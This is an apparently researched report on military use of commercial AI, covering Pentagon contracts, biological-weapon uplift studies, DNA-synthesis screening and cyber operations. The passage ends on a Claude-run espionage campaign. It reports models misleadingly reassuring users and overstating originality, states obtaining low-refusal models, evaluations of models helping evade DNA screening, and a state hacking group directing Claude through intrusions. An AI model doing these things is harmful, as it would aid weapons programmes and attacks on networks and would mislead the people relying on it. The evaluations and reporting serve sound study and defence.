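# Wartime Use of a Large AI Company's Technology: Biological, Cyber, Autonomous-Weapon and Influence Harms, and the Limits Companies Have Set

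## What a large AI company can supply to a war effort

Large technology companies build artificial intelligence (AI) mostly for civilian customers, who use it to write software, search documents, analyse images and look for new medicines. Armed forces can use the same products in a war. Such technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, or both protective and harmful ones. A program that summarises hospital records can also summarise intercepted messages, and software that helps a biologist design a drug may help someone else design a weapon. Researchers and governments also worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, badly chosen bombing targets, weapons that attack without a person deciding to, covert propaganda and mass surveillance. Several companies have tried to forbid some of these uses, and the US government has gone to court with one of them over its restrictions.

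The civilian and military products are often the same, so inspecting the product reveals little about the harm it might do. That harm depends more on what the company hands over, who receives it, and whether the company can still see how it is used or stop that use.

### Five assets

A large AI company may hold five things that an army wants: models, the ability to retrain them, data, computing infrastructure and expert staff.

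A model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training it on huge amounts of text, images or other material. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An army could not quickly build one, partly because of the cost. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A rich state might find that much money, but it would still have to catch up with developers that keep improving their models. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025), told reporters that the leading developer changes every month, "maybe every week" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads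 off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

Retraining means continuing a model's training on new material, so that it learns a customer's vocabulary and tasks, or changes which requests it declines. Retraining a model for an army requires the army's battlefield reports and the company's parameters, training software and expert staff. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing a way to combine these resources. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, companies would train military versions of their models on classified data, which until then the models could be used to process but could not be trained on. Training on a document alters the model's parameters, so the document can influence every later answer rather than a single task. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need security clearance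 to see any of it, and the first trials would use unclassified material. The work would take place in a data centre approved for secret government projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

The third asset is data, which includes training material, records of how people use the company's products and, if the company runs a cloud service, the files its customers store there. Usage records are hard for an army to reproduce. OpenAI serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI, and their requests expose failures faster than any military test programme would. Personal information is easier to get. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include personal data on Americans. An AI company may be more useful for searching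 such data than for supplying it.

Computing infrastructure has moved out of government hands more clearly than any other asset. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the total performance of the machines that train and run AI rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The true shift may be larger, since companies publish less about their machines than public owners do. Epoch AI estimated from chip purchases that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The computing capacity OpenAI used drew 1.9 gigawatts of electricity by then, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Nobody could construct buildings and power lines on that scale in the first months of a war.

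OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. Few large AI companies therefore have all five assets in full, though Google comes closest, and an army that wants a particular model may need two suppliers.

The US government has acknowledged that it lacks technical staff. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical experts, and to set up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. He also ordered a plan for secure computing facilities within 90 days and, within 120 days, procedures for buying new models faster, so that national security staff would no longer have worse AI than the public. The machines and the experts would come later, and the computing facilities depend on Congress providing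 the money.

### How a state differs from a lone misuser

Companies designed many of their safeguards to prevent misuse by anonymous strangers. The technical safeguards around a deployed model, together called the safety stack, typically include trained refusals (the model declines a request), classifiers (separate models that flag or block prohibited requests and answers) and account monitoring. These can work as intended against a member of the public. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes.

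Instead of trying to get past a model's refusal, a state can ask the company for a different model. Anthropic already sells a line called Claude Gov, custom-built for national security customers, and one Pentagon contract document, which both the department and OpenAI describe as a superseded draft, called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A state can also pay for custom training and for far more computing than a lone misuser could buy with a stolen credit card. It also has laboratories with the equipment, materials and trained staff that a lone misuser would still need after getting dangerous advice from a chatbot. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, is making advanced AI available to more than 10,000 of its staff. Anthropic said that the laboratory's wider use of Claude would support work on nuclear deterrence, among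 other fields.

Monitoring is also less useful when the customer is a defence ministry. Companies use it to catch customers who hide their identity or purpose, and a ministry is a legitimate customer that hides neither. If the company objects to what it finds, its last resort is to cut the customer off. The White House wants to remove that option. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable from a commander's point of view, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system in mid-battle, but it also means the company cannot rely on cutting off access as a safeguard.

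A private person who plans a killing is planning a crime, but a soldier who does so in an armed conflict may be acting lawfully. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, sets out which attacks are lawful, and its two most relevant rules here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires the warring parties to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker should expect to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The standard text for both rules is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts both rules as binding.

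Civilians can die in an attack that complies with both rules. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so an AI model that underestimates how many people are in a building undermines it. A model can also undermine distinction by misidentifying a school as a barracks. A company that accepts an "any lawful use" contract clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, adds no limit of its own beyond these rules and domestic law.

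However, states answer to courts, legislatures and voters, unlike an anonymous account holder, and NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. How much this accountability matters depends on what outsiders can learn. Warren complained in July 2026 that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful detail about how it would use its newest AI tools or what testing it had done.

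### Willing, compelled or unaware

A company can become involved in a war in three ways, which raise different questions of blame and remedy. It may take part willingly, by signing a contract and adapting its product to the customer. A government may compel it, using legal powers or the threat of serious commercial loss to obtain a use the company has refused. Or someone may use its product without its knowledge.

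The first two are hard to tell apart in practice. Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, which drew on Reuters, reports that Michael told technology executives in February 2026 that the Pentagon aimed to run frontier models on both unclassified and classified networks, and that officials were pressing for fewer restrictions on users. Anthropic insisted on contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. A rival that signed afterwards did so voluntarily in the legal sense, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic for refusing. NSPM-11 later required agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that repeatedly acts against the new policy.

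An enemy can use a company's technology without the company's knowledge. The defence outlet C4ISRNET, which covered the official American purchases in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), reported a year later that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own defence systems. A company that willingly supplies a military under contract may also not know whether its technology was used in a particular operation. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he replied that he did not know.

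### Four routes of supply

In the simplest arrangement, the developer sells directly to the defence ministry and negotiates the terms itself. Google's Gemini reached the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, this way in December 2025. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon intends the platform to serve more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

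An integrator builds other firms' products into a larger system and sells it. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, does this with the Maven Smart System, military software that brings battlefield data together for commanders, and it deployed Claude on classified networks. Smaller intermediaries let agencies use commercial models on secret material without leaking it. The founder of one of them, Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that this was probably a $2 billion market. An integrator stands between the developer and the people who use its model, and it can also switch to another developer's model. Michael said that all of the Maven work had moved from Claude to other models months before September 2026.

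A cloud host rents out storage and computers, on which customers can run software from any source. A company can therefore support a war effort without providing an AI model. Amazon and Microsoft had worked with the US military in classified settings long before the 2026 agreements, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies*.

The last route is the open-weight model, whose parameters others can download and run without the company that made it. The company cannot suspend users' accounts or read logs of what they do, and an adversary can download the same file. Michael has still called such models a priority because he wants an American alternative to China's.

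Companies often supply a military through several routes at once. In mid-2025, Anthropic had its own contract with the Pentagon, reached classified users through Palantir, and ran its Claude Gov models on Amazon's servers. A limit Anthropic set would have had to hold across all three routes.

### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. DefenseScoop had reported a month earlier that the office had revealed OpenAI's award, which was for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The office said it wanted to use the companies' "technology and talent" to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question.

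At least two of the awards, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were "other transaction" agreements, a form of contract that is quick because it skips much of the usual procurement procedure. It is also well suited to sweetheart deals, one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The sums are small by the industry's standards, since $200 million over two years is 0.4% of what OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026 alone. The Pentagon was buying access to technology that investors and civilian customers had already paid for. Across the department, the Bulletin counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for work with nine notable AI firms.

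The public announcements left out most of what the companies had agreed to do. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted. According to the records, the companies would provide their best language models, brief officials on how the models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and join tabletop exercises, which are discussion-based crisis simulations. Google would also brief the military on how US adversaries use AI. In return, the companies could receive test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. The stated purpose included "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

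The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. In the contracts, the Pentagon reasoned that developers see the next generation of models first. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, and that such forecasts had so far offered little evidence and been skewed towards risks that suit the companies. Both points can be true, and the usual remedy is to have someone independent check the forecasts.

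An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, extended the work to classified networks. The company embeds engineers with the military under the amendment, and they may deploy to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which may contain one. The records show what the companies promised, but how much they have delivered remains largely undisclosed.

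### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced a broader set of deals with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The companies would deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

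The list is longer than the 2025 one and includes more kinds of company. The four earlier companies all developed models. The new group added the large cloud hosts, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Reflection, a start-up that, as Warren pointed out, had not yet released a model publicly. Anthropic was not included. The Pentagon did not publish the terms of the agreements. A person familiar with one of them told AP that it called for human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had signed the same language.

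The department cited user numbers as evidence of progress. GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users in its first five months and almost 1.7 million by July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. These counts show how widely the tools have spread, but they don't measure whether the tools improve military decisions. One US official, speaking anonymously to Vincent in September, was unimpressed with the tools at work, where the platform offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. The official said a personal Claude subscription at home could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

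## Biological design assistance

A biological weapon uses a microbe, a virus or a toxin to harm people, animals or crops. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, but some governments have run secret programmes. In August 2026 Anthropic cited that year's threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The company added that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could speed up those programmes.

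An AI company could help such a programme with two kinds of model. General-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT can explain published research, plan experiments and suggest why they failed. Biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data such as DNA sequences, propose new proteins or genomes (complete sets of an organism's genetic material) or predict their properties.

General models can now build biological design tools, so the line between the two is already blurring. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, asked OpenAI's latest flagship model to reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases beating the published results. A state that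 cannot obtain a design tool may therefore be able to get a general model to rebuild it.

### Where AI could save a weapons programme time

A state weapons programme generally has four stages. Its staff choose or design an agent, test whether it has the intended effect, produce it in quantity and develop a way to deliver it. A failure late in the process can send them back to the beginning.

AI can probably save the most time in design, since much of that work consists of reading, comparing options and proposing candidates. Specialists in biological and chemical defence who tried out one of Anthropic's strongest models found it a very reliable partner for reviewing scientific literature, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks.)

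A model can help choose experiments to test a design and interpret the results, but someone still has to carry out the experiments. Living things are so complicated that designs that look good on a computer often fail in the laboratory. A model that could predict the outcomes of experiments well would save more work, because a laboratory could skip some that would fail. OpenAI has started to measure this ability. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Another new test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself.

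Production and delivery depend more on equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argued that past programmes struggled more with tacit knowledge, and with organising people so that they could share it, than with getting information or materials. A model trained on text lacks whatever knowledge nobody wrote down. How much knowledge that is, and how much it matters, are partly empirical questions.

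### What models know about laboratory work

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure some of this practical knowledge. It had 322 questions, many with images, about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, who had internet access and answered only questions in their own areas, scored 22.1% on average, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, later noted that o3 did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

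Newer models score higher. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in Anthropic's own testing in September 2026, and SecureBio measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from 48.3% to 61% for the models it compares on a related test about human pathogens, on which the median expert scores below 31%.

But the rise has slowed. Mythos 5.1 scored one point below its predecessor, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three points above GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio also found the newer OpenAI model did worse than the older one on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. It described the changes as mixed rather than a distinct step up.

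SecureBio excluded the questions that a model refused to answer, so its figures measure the models' capability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. These higher figures are the relevant ones for a state that has persuaded a company to supply a less restricted version, or has stolen one.

People without training can also use this knowledge, at least on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured uplift, or how much better someone does a task with a model than with the resources they already had. Across eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices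 used them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well.

### Novices in a real laboratory

An AI system's good answers don't show whether it helps people do physical laboratory work. To find out, researchers have to observe people working in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive. Earlier studies of this kind were mostly short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, describes a pilot funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory with staff who had no experience of such work.

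Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, both groups tried to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher, and the staff who graded their samples did not know which group each came from.

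The researchers had decided in advance to judge the models by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

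The group with models did slightly better on measures of partial progress. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, and an effect much larger than 2.6 times looks unlikely.

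The tasks were harder than almost anyone had expected. Subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted that 12% of people would finish without models and 27% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that models make no difference.

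The participants' chat logs help explain the gap between this trial and the computer tests. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a more technical task, and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. The two studies also used different tasks and people, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 does not purely reflect the difference between answering questions and doing the work.

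The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a larger, fivefold uplift, if a future repeat of the trial found one, with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate covers all human-caused outbreaks, not just deliberate attacks by states.

### What trained staff might gain

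Active Site measured whether a model can make up for a lack of training. Even a perfectly precise result for novices would reveal little about a state weapons programme, whose scientists already have the training, colleagues to consult, and years to work through failed attempts.

Trained staff could benefit less than novices, because they already know much of what a model would tell them, or more, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues lean towards the view that trained staff benefit more, and cite other work in which AI sped up trained researchers. Uplift for novices can be measured by whether they complete the work, but a well-funded state would probably complete much of it eventually anyway. For a state, uplift would mostly mean months saved or specialists it no longer had to recruit.

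Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that comes close to this. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A lower threshold, for known weapons, is crossed if a model can significantly help people who have a basic technical education. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 has reached the threshold for known weapons, but treats it as if it has. It judges that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons.

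It based that judgement partly on ratings by outside and in-house experts, who used a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median score was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4. The model reassured users that practical obstacles were not a problem until they challenged it, some of its figures turned out to be guesses, and it kept returning to the same design. People who knew how to question its advice caught more of the errors. This supports the idea that skilled users gain more, although checking takes up some of the time they save.

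Another exercise used a defensive problem to test whether AI could reduce the need for specialists. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists did notice at least one important trade-off that the model had missed. A government short of experts in one narrow field might find this result more useful than any score on a virology test, though the sample was only five teams and they worked only on paper.

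Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did somewhat better in similar exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Both figures are subjective, and a comparison group working without the model would have provided stronger evidence. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, agrees, but complains that nobody has said what result would cross the threshold. He also doubts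 that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

Other published ratings agree. OpenAI classifies both of its GPT-6.2 models as "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 went further, judging that the model without safeguards could significantly help states and other well-resourced threat actors. A model can provide that kind of help long before it can replace a world-leading specialist.

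### Viruses designed by AI

The experiments so far concern general models. The best-known demonstration of a biological design tool involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute announced in 2025 that they had used AI to design complete, working bacteriophage genomes. The journal Science published the study in August 2026.

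Designing a genome is harder than designing a protein. A protein is a single chain that works more or less by itself, while even the simplest genome contains several genes and control elements that have to work together, and one wrong letter can disable it, as Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* explains. The researchers used the genome language models Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn statistical patterns from the DNA of millions of genomes, much as a chatbot's model learns from text, and can then write new sequences. As a precaution, the Evo developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

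In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and Li (2026) describe using the models to generate candidate genomes, then using software to select those that met criteria based on a well-studied natural phage. They had the most promising candidates chemically synthesized and tested them in bacteria. They made nearly 300 designs and obtained 16 working viruses, according to a summary by CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society. A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural one, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do. This could be valuable in medicine, where antibiotic resistance is a growing problem.

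About one design in 20 worked, which is impressive for a first attempt, but the laboratory still had to build and test the other 19. The models had a known phage to imitate, one of the simplest and best understood viruses. CAS points out that as genomes get longer, the number of designs a laboratory must make and screen grows much faster than the cost of computing. AI has thus moved the bottleneck from design to testing. A state with large laboratories can run more tests than a university, but testing a weapon is harder and more dangerous than adding a phage to a dish of bacteria.

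### Would better design make the weapons more useful?

Many military planners have regarded biological weapons as poor weapons. They act slowly, depend on the weather, and may spread to the attacker's own troops or population. An enemy that expects them can protect its soldiers. A state with nuclear weapons also has a more dependable way to threaten mass destruction. President Richard Nixon ended the US offensive programme in 1969, saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

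The United States gave up biological weapons even though its field trials in the 1960s had suggested that they could work over large areas. Part of the case for giving them up was that the country already had nuclear weapons and did not want to show poorer countries that a cheaper alternative was worth having. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but expanded its biological programme.

AI could weaken the traditional argument if it made the effects of a biological weapon easier to predict or confine. No published work has come close to showing that it can. The phage researchers controlled which laboratory bacteria a very simple virus would infect, but a military planner would need to know how a weapon behaves in a large and varied human population. No government could test that realistically without causing the harm itself. The argument also applies mainly to the battlefield. Someone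 who wants to damage an enemy's farms, or to attack without being identified, may not mind a slow effect that looks like a natural outbreak.

A government that thinks its rival is using AI to make biological weapons practical may start its own programme, even if the rival's models are no good at it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The main legal barrier is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same ban covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

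The treaty bans biological agents according to their purpose and has no list of forbidden organisms. It covers agents whatever their origin or method of production, so no one has to amend it when an AI model designs a new one. But inspectors cannot see a purpose the way they can count missiles. Scientists developing a vaccine or a detector may have to keep a dangerous organism and study how it causes disease, using the same kinds of laboratory and many of the same skills as scientists working on an attack.

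Even a government's own lawyers may find it hard to separate defensive biological research from banned weapons work. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that US agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercial equipment, and a model of a Soviet biological bomb, to understand what an enemy could do. The US government said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. Some arms-control experts thought at least the bomb violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

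The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors who visit factories, but members of the biological treaty only exchange voluntary information about their laboratories and can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto. Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

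The Soviet Union showed that, without inspections, a country can sign a ban on biological weapons and secretly keep developing them. It was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology organisation but formed a large part of a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

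The Soviet Union publicly signed the treaty banning biological weapons but continued its programme, and its civilian cover worked for well over a decade. Even with money and staff, the programme did not solve all its technical problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy slowed the work because scientists in one institute often could not learn from those in another. A model trained on the records of all the institutes might have eased that problem, which is one reason to worry about a company's retraining services as well as its chatbots.

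AI companies' usage policies forbid weapons development, and an "any lawful use" clause would not permit a biological weapon either, since the Biological Weapons Convention makes it unlawful. But a health or defence ministry that asks for help with dangerous organisms will describe the work as defensive, usually truthfully. The company has no inspectorate to consult, and if the work is secret, it may not be allowed to know enough to judge whether the description is true.

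### DNA-synthesis screening

A design on a computer has to become physical DNA before it can do harm. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist suppliers, many of which screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Several of the largest suppliers agreed on common standards in 2009, though screening has been mostly voluntary.

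In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed some AI-designed sequences of concern, and worked with suppliers on updates that caught most of them. Evaluators now test whether general models can help people evade screening. In Anthropic's version of the test, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. The company plans to drop the test because a passing design might not work biologically. In a different test run by SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. The customer versions, which have full safeguards, refused every request.

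These results matter most for people who have to buy DNA from a supplier that screens. A state may own synthesis machines or have a domestic supplier that answers to its government, so nobody outside the country would see the order. Customer checks don't help much either, because a national defence laboratory is the kind of customer they are meant to approve.

Screening can still hinder a state that depends on foreign suppliers. It would have to use a front company or give a false reason for its order, and either could leave evidence for an intelligence service to find. Governments can also restrict exports of the machines that make DNA. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls, includes some automated DNA synthesisers on its control list. These controls may delay a country without a biotechnology industry, but they do little to stop one that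 already has the machines or can build them.

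## Cyber operations

A cyber operation uses computers to spy on, disrupt or damage other people's computers, or the equipment those computers control. An AI model can do more of the work than in a biological weapons programme, because there is no laboratory stage and the targets run on code, which models read and write well. With a network connection and the right tools, a model can carry out the work itself instead of advising a person.

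### The stages of an operation

Specialists divide cyber operations into stages in different ways. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by an American defence contractor that sells cyber services, lists seven, but four cover the essentials. The attacker finds a flaw, such as a programming mistake or an exposed password, and uses it to get into one computer. They then move through the network towards the systems they want, collecting more passwords and permissions on the way. Finally, they cause an effect, such as copying files or shutting down a machine. Flaws still unknown to the software's maker, called zero-days, are especially valuable to attackers because no patch (a corrective update) exists.

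Frontier models have completed the first three stages without human help in tests, on networks with no human defenders. They have also done most of the work of the fourth stage in a real operation, where the effect was data theft. There is less public evidence about physical effects, such as cutting off electricity. A power station's control system may be decades old and unlike any other, and an attacker who wants it to fail at a particular hour has to understand it in detail. Such sabotage will probably need human specialists for longer than theft does.

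### Espionage, disruption and the law of war

The law of war does not forbid espionage itself, although nearly every country punishes foreign spies under its own laws. A state therefore does not violate the law of war just by using a model to copy its enemy's plans.

Disruption is harder to classify. The rules of distinction and proportionality apply mainly to "attacks", so lawyers have to decide when a cyber operation is one. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, counts an operation as an attack if the attacker can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed about whether this includes operations that only stop a system from working, and most did not consider data an object. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a wider view and considers disabling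 a computer network during an armed conflict an attack, whatever the method.

Civilian services have the strongest protection, and the law adds special rules for hospitals and drinking-water supplies. Systems that serve both military and civilian users cause most of the difficulty. A power grid that supplies both a naval base and a city can be a lawful target, but the attacker must first estimate what the loss of power would do to the city. That estimate can be badly wrong. In 2017 malicious software that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world, and the White House later put the damage at $10 billion. The consequences may be even harder to foresee if an attacker lets a model choose its own path through a network.

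Cyber espionage and sabotage can look identical until the last stage of an operation. US agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water and transport systems, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Until such a group acts, the network's owner can only guess whether it intends to spy or sabotage, and an AI company that saw its model being used to map the network would face the same uncertainty.

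### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

The best-documented case of a state using a commercial model for hacking is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. A group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

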